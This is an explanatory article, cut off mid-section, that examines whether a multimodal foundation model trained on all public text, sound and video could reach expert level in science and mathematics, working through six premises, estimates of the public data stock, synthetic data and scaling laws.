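# Whether multimodal foundation models trained on all public data could reach human-level performance across science and mathematics

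## The claim and the premises it rests on

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Since about 2020, some people in AI have held that a single foundation model trained to predict nearly all publicly available text, sound and video could acquire general reasoning and perform at expert level across the sciences and mathematics. Critics expect the data to run out first, or doubt that a machine that predicts human work can ever go beyond it. The forecast combines several claims, and people who argue about it often have different versions in mind.

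### How developers build a foundation model

A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units with adjustable connections between them. The strengths of these connections are the model's parameters, and a large model has billions. An algorithm sets them during training by measuring how badly the network predicts its data, called the loss, and shifting each parameter slightly to reduce the loss. Most current models use a design called the transformer, which takes in a sequence of items and, at each position, draws on the other positions most relevant to it.

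The items are tokens. Software cuts a text into words and word fragments before the model processes it, and can similarly cut an image into small patches. Modalities are kinds of data, such as text, images, sound and video.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the first and broadest, the model repeatedly predicts parts of its data, and the data itself supplies the correct answers. The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson described this stage for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk he gave in November 2022 during a year's leave at OpenAI. The network, which has 175 billion parameters, is given a stretch of text from the internet and guesses the next word, trillions of times. Predicting text this way is useful because a plausible continuation of a question is its answer, and a plausible continuation of a request for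 an essay is the essay.

Everything after that is post-training. Developers fine-tune the model on worked examples or use reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something and receives a reward if the result is good. In mathematics and programming, a computer can often judge the result. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards uses these automatic checks to mark answers right or wrong, and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Even a finished model can do better with more inference-time computation, which is the computation it uses to answer each question, for instance on a long chain of written reasoning or on many separate attempts.

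### One sequence for text, sound and video

A transformer processes sequences of vectors (lists of numbers), and nothing in its design is specific to language. It can take as input any data that software can convert into such a sequence.

DALL-E, the image generator that OpenAI announced in January 2021, is a simple case. One network learned a vocabulary of 8,192 image tokens, each representing a region of roughly 8 by 8 pixels, so a 256-by-256-pixel picture became a grid of 1,024 tokens. OpenAI put up to 256 caption tokens before the image tokens and trained a transformer to continue the sequence. To generate a picture, the transformer predicted image tokens one at a time from a caption, and a separate network turned them into pixels.

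*Unified-IO 2* (Lu, Clark and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to sound, video and robot actions. The model is several generations old, but it shows the steps clearly. Text enters as word fragments. A pretrained vision network turns an image into a series of vectors, and a further layer converts these into the format that the transformer uses for words. Up to 4.08 seconds of sound become a spectrogram, a picture of which frequencies are loud at each moment, and a pretrained audio network processes it in the same way. For video, the model takes the current frame in detail and up to four earlier frames, each compressed into 32 tokens. Earlier stretches of sound get 16 tokens each. Robot movements are written as commands such as "move ahead". A single transformer then processes all of these inputs as one sequence.

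The output is a row of tokens too. Decoders turn it into text, a picture (1,024 tokens) or a clip of sound (512 tokens).

Lu and colleagues trained the central transformer from scratch on 1 trillion text tokens, 1 billion image-text pairs, 180 million video clips and smaller amounts of other material. The largest version had 7 billion parameters. It is a native multimodal model, meaning that it learned from several modalities from the start. Developers at the time commonly attached a vision network to a finished language model instead.

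Lu and colleagues found that mixing modalities made training unstable. Training was stable on images alone and on images with text, but when they added video, the gradients, which the algorithm uses to compute its adjustments, grew uncontrollably. In a larger run on every modality, the loss exploded after 350,000 steps. They found extreme values in the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that weighs one position against another, and stabilised training by rescaling those values and making other changes to the design.

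So by the end of 2023, the format was not an obstacle. But four earlier frames at 32 tokens each capture very little of a video. The amount of video data a model can learn from depends partly on how many tokens its designer uses for each second of video.

### Where the claim comes from

The argument behind the forecast is older than these designs and began with models trained only on text. GPT-3 was 117 times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, and could learn new tasks from a few examples in its prompt, an ability OpenAI had not built in. In his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the independent writer Gwern took this as evidence for what he called the strong scaling hypothesis. It holds that once researchers have a design that scales, they can simply train ever larger networks on ever more data, and sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all that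 data. He attributed to DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, a weaker version in which scale matters but people must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece.

Gwern explains why prediction should lead to intelligence by describing what a model learns as its loss falls. Loss here is the number of bits the model needs per character of text, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss. An untrained model needs eight bits. Learning how often letters and spaces occur brings this down to about five, learning which words exist to three or four, and learning which words go together to somewhat under three. At around two bits, the model's sentences begin to make sense. People predicting text in the same way need about 0.7 bits.

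The harder something is to learn, the less it improves a model's predictions. A model with no grasp of gender has to guess between "he" and "she" in a sentence about a woman. This adds one bit to its prediction loss, or less than 0.02 bits per character in a sentence of about seventy characters. Keeping track of who is alive in a story, or of what a freezer does to ice cream, reduces the loss by even less. Gwern concluded that the last few bits contain most of what people mean by intelligence, and that "nothing less than true understanding will suffice for ideal prediction".

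The argument makes it plausible that a model with a low enough loss would have to reason, but it leaves open whether any affordable training run will reach that loss. Gwern knew this and listed the ways it could go wrong. Training might need more text than exists or impossibly large models, the design might be incapable of abstraction, or the model might only absorb facts. He concluded from GPT-3 that none of these had happened so far, since its loss fell about as OpenAI had expected from earlier, smaller models. That is good evidence that the loss was still falling on trend in 2020, but weak evidence about whether it will keep falling until the model has to reason.

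Gwern also complained that GPT-3 had learned from a single impoverished modality, text scraped from the web. Several people proposed adding other modalities at about the same time. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Ilya Sutskever*, a short piece looking ahead to 2021, that processing text and images together "should make models smarter", because people learn from what they see and hear as well as from what they read. He called this an unproven aspiration. MIT Technology Review (February 2021) reported that the next generation of language models would include other skills, such as image recognition, and that OpenAI was already extending GPT-3 in this way.

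People discussing DALL-E online had by then gone further and asked how close OpenAI could come to general intelligence by applying the same method, with longer sequences, to every kind of linked media on the internet, including scientific data. One answer was that this would hardly help, because text already holds the structure of intelligent thought, a megabyte of pixels teaches far less than a megabyte of prose, and deafblind people reason perfectly well. The reply was that the best text was nearly exhausted, so other media would have to make up the shortfall. Both positions could be true, since the first concerns what video can teach and the second how much text is left, and that would be the worst case for the forecast.

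In a 2022 lecture, Aaronson asked whether scaled-up models would eventually match or exceed human abilities in all domains, "or at least all intellectual ones". He did not consider their silly mistakes strong evidence against this. GPT-3 had confidently answered that a two-legged cheetah would outrun a four-legged zebra, but newer models kept fixing such errors. He saw the limited supply of data as a deeper objection. Developers had already used most of the public text on the internet, and he doubted that adding YouTube, TikTok and Instagram would make a model smarter rather than dumber. But he noted that more computation can often extract more from the same data.

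Aaronson offered his doubt about video in passing, without experimental evidence. YouTube holds university lectures and laboratory demonstrations, and developers can choose what they train on, though the doubt is somewhat plausible because most uploaded video contains little reasoning. Six months before the lecture, Gwern had argued more hopefully in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* that early attempts to train one model on several modalities had the right idea and lacked only data and computation. He also thought that breadth could delay the general reasoning it is supposed to produce, because a model that must master very many tasks has a lot to memorise before general reasoning starts to help.

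In *On being wrong about AI* (December 2023), Aaronson conceded that scaling had worked far better than he had expected. Many of his academic colleagues still predicted a plateau for lack of data, and thought that language models would only ever blend old ideas. Aaronson wrote that he did not know whether they were right.

### The argument in six premises

The forecast is easier to test as an argument with numbered steps.

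1. Supply: enough public data exists to train such a model.
2. Scaling: the loss keeps falling as developers scale up training on all modalities together.
3. Transfer: sound and video improve reasoning as well as perception.
4. Understanding: learning to predict the data teaches a model how the world works.
5. Surpassing: the model can do better than the human work it learned from.
6. Sufficiency: expert science needs nothing that public data lacks.

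Without more data, training can improve a model only as far as the existing data allows, however well the model would have used more. A shortage need not stop progress immediately, because, as Aaronson points out, extra computation can partly substitute for extra data, but each further gain would take more computation.

Scaling itself could also fail while data and money remained. Adding more could reduce the loss by less and less until it flattened out, or the modalities could interfere with one another, so that a model became worse at text because it had to learn video. The instability that Lu and colleagues met was an engineering problem that could be fixed, but competition between modalities for a limited number of parameters could be harder to fix. A falling loss also means only that the model predicts better. As Aaronson pointed out in 2023, nobody understands deep learning well enough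 to say which abilities will appear at which scale, so a smoothly falling loss does not guarantee a model that can do physics as well as a physicist.

If the transfer premise is false, training on images and audio will improve the model's perception but not its reasoning. The forecast would then rest on text alone. It could still come true, since Gwern's original argument doesn't depend on images, but its supporters would lose their usual answer to a shortage of text, which is that other kinds of data can make up for it.

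Suppose next that the model predicts well by exploiting surface regularities. It would answer questions that resemble its training data but fail when circumstances change, for instance when asked what an untried intervention would do. It would lack a world model, an internal representation from which a system can work out how a situation will develop, including after an action. A system without one can often pass examinations, but it can't design an experiment.

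Aaronson's colleagues denied the premise of surpassing, that a model can exceed its sources, when they spoke of old ideas in a statistical blender. Public data contains much more ordinary work than excellent work, and a perfect predictor would reproduce that mixture, including the mistakes. If the model can't exceed its sources, it can at most equal the best of them when a prompt calls for that, and it can't produce new results. It would not be doing science, though an assistant that could give textbook-quality answers in every subject would still be valuable.

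Unlike the other premises, sufficiency concerns science more than models. Scientists publish only part of what they know. Raw measurements, failed attempts and manual skills mostly stay in the laboratory, and some questions cannot be answered from any record because nobody has made the necessary measurements. If the premise is false, models would probably perform well in mathematics, where a written proof contains nearly everything needed to check it, and less well wherever progress depends on new observations.

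A person can find each of the six premises likely and still doubt the conclusion. If each premise independently had a four in five chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be only about one in four. That estimate is too low for the forecast, because the premises are linked (a model with real understanding would probably also transfer well between modalities) and because the forecast could be right even without transfer.

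### The narrow claim and the broad claim

The six premises support two different conclusions. The narrow claim is that pretraining on all public data is enough by itself for human-level performance across science and mathematics. The broad claim is that this pretraining is enough once developers add post-training and inference-time computation.

Gwern's essay contains both claims. He uses bits per character to argue for the narrow one, that prediction alone, carried far enough, forces understanding. His forecast describes something different, a multimodal transformer 100 times larger than GPT-3, trained on 100 times the data, including video and robotics, and used as the backbone of a reinforcement-learning agent practising on thousands of tasks. He framed it as a half-joking question about what people might soon be discussing. An editorial note of October 2025 reads "Roughly, yes." The note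 confirms his forecast of what laboratories would build, but not that the result performs at expert level.

During 2025, gains in capability came increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. The systems that do best on mathematics and science have been through a great deal of reinforcement learning, so their successes are evidence about the broad claim but provide little evidence about the narrow one. Testing the narrow claim would require examining a model after pretraining and before any post-training.

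Some premises also become easier to defend on the broad claim. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards lets a model learn from its own attempts, which eases a shortage of human data and offers a way to exceed the quality of that data. It does much less to support the premise that public data is sufficient. A computer can check a proof, but no automatic check will establish that a new compound is safe unless somebody has measured its effects. The broad claim can also be met too easily. Because fine-tuning is post-training, a model that reached expert level in pharmacology only after fine-tuning on a drug company's unpublished results would satisfy the claim as worded, even though it would be evidence against the idea that public data suffices.

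### What human-level performance means

"Human level" can mean at least three different standards. The lowest is answering examination questions, which have known answers and which a well-prepared student can solve with standard methods. The next is solving hard problems with known answers, such as those of the International Mathematical Olympiad, the yearly contest for the best school pupils. Specialists know the methods these problems require, but finding the right combination takes ingenuity. The highest is original research, where nobody knows the answer and part of the work is noticing when the question itself is a poor one.

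The borders are not sharp. In 2022 Aaronson found it extremely plausible that within five years mathematicians like him would use AI systems to prove the lemmas in their papers, the smaller results needed to prove the main theorem. Proving such a lemma is research because nobody has done it before, but a person has already chosen the lemma and believes it is true. Problems with known answers can also be hard to use as tests. Mark Srednicki, commenting on Aaronson's 2023 post, proposed testing whether a mathematical AI could find the "elementary" proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes thin out among larger numbers, from elementary facts alone. All public text presumably includes that proof, so the test works for a model trained on that text only if someone first removes the proof from the data.

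At each level, it also matters which humans are used for comparison. On exam questions, the average person is a very low bar, because most adults would fail an undergraduate organic chemistry exam, and a chemist is a much higher one. Most people do no original research, so the only useful comparison there is with experts. A model that matched a good chemist in chemistry would equal one person, but no person has ever matched the specialists in every field at once. If "human-level performance across science and mathematics" means expert level in all fields, it therefore describes a standard for the scientific community as a whole.

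In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. People who agree on every fact about a model that can do this but cannot run an experiment may still disagree about whether it has reached human level. Someone who takes the phrase to mean solving hard problems with known answers in a single field will say that it has, and that it has surpassed nearly all humans. A biologist may answer that it has never picked a question worth asking and cannot find out whether a particular protein binds to a particular drug. The gold-medal scores support the forecast at the second level in mathematics, where the examiners already had the solutions. They leave open whether the same models could contribute to a laboratory's work, where someone has to run the experiment to get an answer.

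## How much public text, sound and video there is

Whether there is enough public data depends partly on what "public" means. The strictest definition covers only the indexed web, which consists of pages that search engines list and anyone can open without an account. Most open training sets come from Common Crawl, a free archive of scraped pages that holds part of the indexed web.

Books and scientific papers are public in the looser sense that anyone may buy them, though many are behind paywalls. If publishers issue ten million papers a year at 10,000 tokens each, thirty years of papers come to 3 trillion tokens. A hundred million books at 100,000 tokens each come to 10 trillion. Both totals are small compared with the web, but these works contain much of the expert knowledge that the forecast depends on.

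Anyone can watch a YouTube video, but YouTube's terms forbid bulk downloading, so Google, which owns the site, can train on the archive more easily than its competitors. Most Facebook and Instagram posts require a login and don't appear in search results. Private messages aren't public, so a model that needed them to reach human-level performance would be evidence against the forecast as worded.

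Developers can access far more public data than they may lawfully use. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?*, a 2024 report by the research institute Epoch AI, predicts that copyright will reduce the quality of training data more than its quantity. Bloggers keep the copyright in their posts, but they can rarely prove that a developer used their work or afford a lawsuit. Publishers can sue or sell licences, and The Atlantic, TIME and Vox Media have licensed their content to OpenAI. In June 2025 a US federal district judge held in *Bartz v. Anthropic* that training on lawfully purchased books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not. One district judge's ruling doesn't settle the law, but it suggests that developers could lawfully train in the United States on books they buy.

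### Estimating the stock of text

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues made the most detailed estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022), an Epoch AI paper that they rewrote in 2024 with new methods and figures. They first estimated the size of Google's index. They took 100 words whose frequency they knew from a large sample of web pages and checked how many results Google reported for each. For example, if one sampled page in a thousand contains a word, and Google reports 250 million pages with it, the index holds about 250 billion pages. Their median estimate was also about 250 billion, with a 95% range from 100 billion to 1.2 trillion.

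They then turned pages into tokens. In year *y*, the stock is

S(y) = N × B × T × (1 + g)^(y − 2024)

where *N* is the number of pages, *B* the bytes of plain text on an average page (about 7,000), *T* the tokens per byte (about one for every four bytes) and *g* the yearly growth, which they put between 0 and 10%. The central values multiply out to roughly 440 trillion tokens for 2024. A simulation over the full range of each quantity gave a median of 510 trillion and a 95% range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. For Common Crawl alone the median was 130 trillion.

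As a check, they estimated how much text people produce. They put uploads in 2024 at 180 to 500 trillion tokens and scaled that figure for other years by the number of internet users. This gave about 3,100 trillion tokens for the whole web. That total includes pages that no search engine lists, so it is an upper bound.

Much of this text is spam, boilerplate or duplication. Based on filtering experiments, Villalobos and colleagues judged that developers could use between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without losing much performance. But a model can train on the same text several times, which they counted as multiplying the stock by up to five, so the two adjustments nearly cancel. In a summary of the rewritten paper, Villalobos and colleagues (2024) put the effective stock at around 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% range of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

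The estimate of 300 trillion usable tokens is accurate to within an order of magnitude at best. It depends heavily on the number of results Google reports, and Google's programming interface reports about twice as many as its website for the same searches. The estimate also covers text on all subjects. Filtering out junk leaves recipes and football reports in place, so the 300 trillion tokens could include very little advanced chemistry.

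Villalobos and colleagues estimated that closed platforms such as Facebook hold on the order of a quadrillion tokens (1,000 trillion), and messaging apps about as much again. Using all of this private data would gravely violate privacy and would delay running out of data by only about a year and a half, because training sets had been growing by a factor of 2.4 a year.

### Whether the predicted dates have held

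Epoch AI's first forecast, *Will we run out of ML data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues, 2022), predicted that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026, low-quality text between 2030 and 2050, and visual data between 2030 and 2060. The central date for high-quality text was 2024, which the rewritten paper moved to 2028, with an 80% range of 2026 to 2032.

Two findings account for the change. The first forecast failed mainly because it defined high-quality text too narrowly, as a roughly even mix of web pages and curated works such as books and papers, about 10 trillion tokens in all. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could train a better model than the curated collections, which made the high-quality stock about five times larger. Other experiments showed that repeating text did little harm, which effectively multiplied the stock by a further two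 to five.

Recent open models can be used as a rough check on the newer dates. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, pretrained both of its V4 models, released in 2026, on more than 32 trillion. If training sets had kept growing by a factor of 2.4 a year, Llama's 15 trillion would have become about 86 trillion by 2026. If DeepSeek's total grew at that rate from now on, it would reach 300 trillion around the end of 2028. At the slower rate of growth between these two models, it would reach 300 trillion around 2032.

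Both dates fall within Epoch AI's range, so the forecast has held so far, but two models from different companies are weak evidence. The leading closed developers do not publish the size of their training sets. Slower growth could mean that developers have moved computation into reinforcement learning, or that they are already struggling to find more text that passes their filters.

The scenarios in which text runs out sooner look less plausible. Developers often train a small model on far more text than is most efficient for training, because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that developers would exhaust the stock of public text by 2025 if they used 100 times the efficient ratio of text to parameters. DeepSeek's 32 trillion tokens are about a tenth of that stock.

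### What an hour of video comes to in tokens

Text tokens are a fairly stable unit because common tokenizers produce similar counts, but video has no such standard. If a developer samples an hour of video at one frame a second and uses 256 tokens per frame, the pictures come to 3,600 × 256 = 921,600 tokens. Someone speaking for the whole hour at 150 words a minute says 9,000 words, which is 11,250 text tokens at Epoch AI's rate of 0.8 words per token, or 12,000 at 0.75, another common rate. The pictures therefore take about eighty times as many tokens as the words.

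Other settings give very different totals for the same hour.

| Frames sampled | Tokens per frame | Visual tokens per hour | Compared with the speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 a second | 1,024 | 88,473,600 | about 7,900 times |
| 1 a second | 1,024 | 3,686,400 | about 330 times |
| 1 a second | 256 | 921,600 | about 80 times |
| 1 a second | 32 | 115,200 | about 10 times |
| 1 every ten seconds | 32 | 11,520 | about the same |

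The tokenizer settings are realistic. Chameleon-34B, Meta's multimodal model, uses 1,024 tokens for an image, and at least one tokenizer uses only 32. The film contains the same events in every row, so the token total reflects the designer's choices more than what a model could learn.

Tokens also differ in how much information they can carry. A token from a vocabulary of 2,048 carries at most 11 bits, while one from a text vocabulary of 65,536 can carry up to 16. Epoch AI therefore counts 32 of the 11-bit tokens as 32 × 11/16 = 22 text tokens.

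Published totals for multimodal models also need careful interpretation. Our World in Data's *Data points used to train notable artificial intelligence systems* (2026) counts images for vision systems, words for language systems and timesteps for game-playing systems, and warns that totals should be compared only within one domain. A native multimodal model doesn't fit into any single domain. For example, the models in *More Than Seeing* (2026) trained on 250 billion tokens of text and 75 billion "multimodal" tokens. The second figure includes both image patches and the words that accompany them, so it doesn't show how much of the training was visual.

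### How much image, video and sound there is

Estimates for the whole internet have the same difficulties. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that people take a couple of trillion photographs a year, and that each is worth about 30 text tokens. They got 30 by taking the geometric mean of three, which comes from an estimate of how much information a small image holds, and the several hundred tokens that image encoders often use per image. Ten years of photographs come to about 300 trillion tokens. But most photographs stay on phones and in private accounts, so the public stock must be smaller, perhaps much smaller.

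For video, they started from the 500 hours that people upload to YouTube every minute, or about a trillion seconds a year. They stated that ten years of this, at 30 tokens a second, comes to 100 trillion tokens, but it comes to 300 trillion. They then scaled up from YouTube's 7% share of internet traffic to about 1,350 trillion tokens for all video. Their other inputs give that figure only at about ten tokens a second. At 30, the total would exceed 4,000 trillion.

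Epoch AI's scaling report instead starts from YouTube, which has around 14 billion videos averaging a little over ten minutes, or 8.6 trillion seconds in total. The report assumes that the whole internet holds not much more, about 10 trillion seconds. It adds 10 trillion images, a number again based on how many pictures people take. At 22 tokens for each image or second of video, the images and video come to about 400 trillion tokens, close to the number of text tokens on the indexed web.

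The report calls the conversion rate "an extremely rough guess" and gives a range of 2 to 290 tokens. At those rates, the same images and video would amount to between 40 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of the indexed text, and 5,800 trillion, more than ten times the indexed text.

Sound adds less. Epoch AI estimates that there are between 500 billion and 1 trillion seconds of public audio that doesn't merely duplicate video or text. At just under 100 tokens a second, that is about 50 to 100 trillion tokens.

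After allowing for quality, repetition and growth, the report estimates that developers will have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens by 2030. The top of the range assumes that there are now 2,000 trillion text tokens and 4,000 trillion visual ones, that the total doubles by 2030, and that developers discard 80% of it as poor quality and train on the rest ten times. Each assumption is possible, but the estimate reaches the top of the range only if all of them hold.

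Villalobos and colleagues concluded that images and video would not meaningfully delay the point when training data runs out. A few months later, the scaling report estimated that images and video could triple the available data and allow training runs about ten times as large. These conclusions are compatible. If a model's parameters grow in proportion to its data, as is usually recommended, computation grows with the square of the data, so three times the data supports about nine times the computation. But if training datasets keep growing at their historical rate of 2.4 times a year, a tripled stock would last only about fifteen months longer. Models also appear to need more data for vision than for language, so visual tokens may run out sooner than this estimate implies.

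### Information density and overlap

Even an exact count of the data would not determine how much a model could learn from it. Some researchers think that text holds most of what is useful. Henighan and colleagues (2020) estimated that a 32-by-32-pixel picture adds about as much information to its caption as two or three words, and Epoch AI uses their work for its lower bound. Villalobos and colleagues allow that the useful information in videos may be overwhelmingly in the speech. Successive frames also resemble each other, so video compresses well. An hour of high-definition video takes up about a gigabyte, or 0.28 megabytes a second, while a single high-resolution photograph can take up 2 megabytes.

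*The Future of Multimodal Does not Involve Text*, an essay by a researcher in multimodal learning, makes the opposing case. The author describes a photograph of a boat between two cliffs in more than ninety words, but the description still leaves out the pattern of the ripples, the shapes of the rocks and the exact shades of green. Captions keep a few concepts and discard nearly everything else. Video and sound can be matched without labels because an event such as a door slamming is visible and audible at the same moment. The author predicts that in five to ten years the most powerful multimodal systems will learn mainly from video and sound, with text as a convenient interface.

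The two camps disagree partly because they count different things. The exact pattern of ripples on water takes many bits to record, but most of those bits describe chance details, and a physics textbook gives the equation for water waves in one line. But words may not adequately describe a surgeon's hand movements or the look of a contaminated cell culture, and biologists need to recognise contamination. The supply premise depends on how much science a model learns from each extra token, which neither file size nor caption length measures.

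The totals also count some content more than once. A recorded lecture, its subtitles, its slides and the textbook it is based on add four sets of tokens but contain much the same content. Epoch AI adjusts for this overlap in audio by counting at most 1 trillion seconds as separate, although most of the internet's 10 trillion seconds of video have soundtracks. It makes no comparable deduction for what pictures and video share with text. The sum of all modalities therefore probably overstates how much there is to learn, even if it correctly measures how long a developer could keep training on new tokens.

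### Sutskever's argument and the replies

The best-known argument that a limited supply of data will end progress in pretraining comes from Ilya Sutskever, who had been hopeful about multimodal training in 2020. In a talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024, he argued that computing power keeps growing through better chips and larger clusters, while data does not, because there is only one internet. He compared data to fossil fuel, which people can use up but cannot quickly replace, and concluded that pretraining in its familiar form would end. He expected developers to turn to AI agents, synthetic data and inference-time computation.

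Even without an exact figure for the stock, it is clear that demand growing by a factor of 2.4 a year will soon overtake a supply growing by less than 10% a year. Sutskever did not predict that AI would stop improving. His argument counts more against the narrow claim than the broad claim, because the broad claim allows most of the alternatives he listed.

Developers could also keep improving their models for some time after reaching the data limit by making them larger. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that, with the data fixed at 300 trillion tokens, this would yield gains equivalent to as much as a hundredfold increase in computation under normal scaling. Achieving those gains would actually require 100 to 1,000 times more computation, and progress would slow over three to six years before reaching a plateau.

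Developers can also train on the same data more than once. Villalobos and colleagues report that Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) found that repetition or added computer code could make up for losing as much as 75% of the text. With repetition, this means showing a model the remaining quarter four times. Each further pass helps less. Their fitted formula implies that repetition can multiply the effective size of a dataset by 3 to 15 at most, and the upper end would take an impractical number of passes. Repetition is sometimes better than adding weaker material, and in one set of filtering experiments, training repeatedly on the best tenth of a web crawl worked about as well as using the rest. But the effective stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes the gain from repetition, so that gain cannot be counted again.

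Transcribed speech is a safer and smaller source of tokens. If people spoke continuously through all 10 trillion seconds of video on the internet, the transcripts would total about 31 trillion tokens. That is nearly the size of DeepSeek's training set but only about 6% of the indexed web, and the real total must be lower because much video is music, games or silence. Podcasts, at about 350 billion seconds, would add roughly a trillion tokens. Lectures and seminars may be more useful than their size suggests, since people explain things aloud that they never write down. A transcript loses tone and background noise, but it uses about three tokens per second of speech, compared with close to a hundred for an audio encoder.

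Synthetic data has no comparable limit on volume. OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year, according to a report that Villalobos and colleagues cite. Ten million people typing eight hours every day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

Models may lose information when they learn from other models. Shumailov and colleagues (2023) found that when each generation of a model learns from the previous one's output, the results become increasingly uniform and unrealistic, an effect known as model collapse. Rare material is especially vulnerable. If one sentence in a million concerns an unusual mineral, a model that generates 100,000 sentences will probably never mention it, and a successor trained only on those sentences would then learn nothing about it. Expert science consists largely of such rare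 material, so a model could stay fluent while losing the expert knowledge that is most important to the forecast.

Collapse is not inevitable, however. Several groups, including Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), reduced the damage by mixing synthetic text with human text. Developers would sensibly do the same, since they have no reason to delete the human text. Mixing prevents some of the loss but doesn't add knowledge. Other experiments found that repeated training on synthetic data brought diminishing or negative returns.

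Automatic checks can add something new to synthetic data. A program can generate many candidate proofs or pieces of code, test them and keep only those that pass. AlphaGeometry, which solves geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic data. Epoch AI estimates that generating good synthetic text would roughly double the computation needed for training. It assumes that a model with *N* parameters, reasoning step by step with ten times the usual computation, writes text for a successor trained with ten times the computation. Generating each token takes about 20*N* operations, and training the successor on it takes about 19*N*. Epoch also assumes that the extra reasoning improves the text as much as ten times more training would have improved the model. Nobody had shown this at the scale of a leading model's pretraining when Epoch published its estimate.

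Epoch AI suggests that the method could extend beyond mathematics and code, because reviewing a research paper is often easier than writing one. That is plausible when the reviewer is looking for errors of logic, but not when only an experiment can settle a claim.

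## Scaling laws for models that learn from several kinds of data

A large stock of data is useful only if the loss keeps falling as developers train larger models on more of it. Researchers test this with scaling laws, which are formulas that relate the loss to model size, the amount of data and the amount of computation. They train many small models, fit a formula to the results and use it to predict the loss of a larger one.

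### The formula and a worked example

The most widely used scaling law is

L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

*L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain for an infinitely large model with unlimited data, since no model can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and α determines how quickly it shrinks as the model grows. The third term is the extra loss from limited data, and β determines how quickly it shrinks as the amount of data grows. Researchers find *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β by fitting the formula to their results.

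Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes C ≈ 6ND operations, each a single addition or multiplication. For each token, the network performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. A model with 1 billion parameters therefore needs about 1.2 × 10^20 operations to train on 20 billion tokens.

A developer with a fixed budget can train a large model on little data or a small model on a lot. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind worked out the best balance for text in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Their fit has E = 1.693, A ≈ 406, α = 0.339, B ≈ 411 and β = 0.285, with the loss in nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). With a budget of 6 × 10^23 operations, *N* times *D* must equal 10^23, and the formula gives these losses:

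| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.2 billion | 24 trillion | 0.223 | 0.063 | 1.979 |
| 42 billion | 2.4 trillion | 0.102 | 0.122 | 1.917 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.086 | 0.141 | 1.920 |
| 420 billion | 0.24 trillion | 0.047 | 0.234 | 1.974 |

The loss is lowest where α × A/N^α equals β × B/D^β. At that point, making the model 1% larger and the dataset 1% smaller lowers one term by as much as it raises the other. The best model here has about 42 billion parameters and trains on about 2.4 trillion tokens. A model ten times larger or smaller has a loss about 0.06 nats higher, but one with 70 billion parameters does almost as well as the best. The same condition implies that the best model size grows as C^0.46 and the best amount of data as C^0.54. With ten times the computation, the best model is about 2.9 times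 as large and trains on about 3.5 times as much data.

Hoffmann and colleagues also estimated the optimum in two other ways, which gave a somewhat larger model size. They trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better on most tests than DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had four times as many parameters and used similar computation but was trained on only 300 billion tokens.

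Two years earlier, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI had reached a different conclusion in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They showed that a language model's loss falls smoothly over many orders of magnitude of computation (C), but recommended that model size grow as C^0.73 and data only as C^0.27. Developers who followed this advice built models that were too large for their data, such as GPT-3, which was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter.

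Later researchers traced the disagreement to details of method, including which parameters to count, how long to warm up the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) and whether to retune the settings for each model size (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, *Small-Scale Experiments*, 2026). These choices affect small models most, and most multimodal scaling experiments use small models.

### Extending the laws beyond text

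Henighan and colleagues found in 2020 that the same kind of curve, a power law plus a constant, also fits models of images, video, captioned images and mathematics problems. The best model size grew with computation at nearly the same rate in every domain. When they fine-tuned their image models to classify images, classification kept improving with model size even after the loss on predicting images had levelled off. These results made it plausible that scaling would work for any modality. But Henighan and colleagues mostly trained a separate model for each domain, so they could not tell whether modalities compete inside one model.

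Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues directly studied how different kinds of data compete within one model in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (2023). They ran more than 250 experiments on seven kinds of data, including images, speech and computer code, with models of up to 30 billion parameters. Their formula predicts the loss of a model trained on two kinds of data. It starts with the average of the losses from training on each separately, subtracts a constant for the most that the two can help each other, and adds two terms for competition. One of these terms shrinks as the model grows, and the other shrinks as the data grows.

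If the formula is right, combining two modalities can reduce performance in a small model but improve it in a large one. Aghajanyan and colleagues tested this by training a 30-billion-parameter model on speech and text, which clearly outperformed the corresponding models trained on speech or text alone. This is encouraging for the forecast, especially because it involves sound, but it is a single large test of one pair of modalities.

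### Images and text in one model

For *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025) trained 457 models, most with between 0.3 and 4 billion active parameters (the parameters a model uses for any one token). The usual training mixture was 45% captioned images, 45% web documents containing both text and images, and 10% plain text. The models took images and text as input but produced only text.

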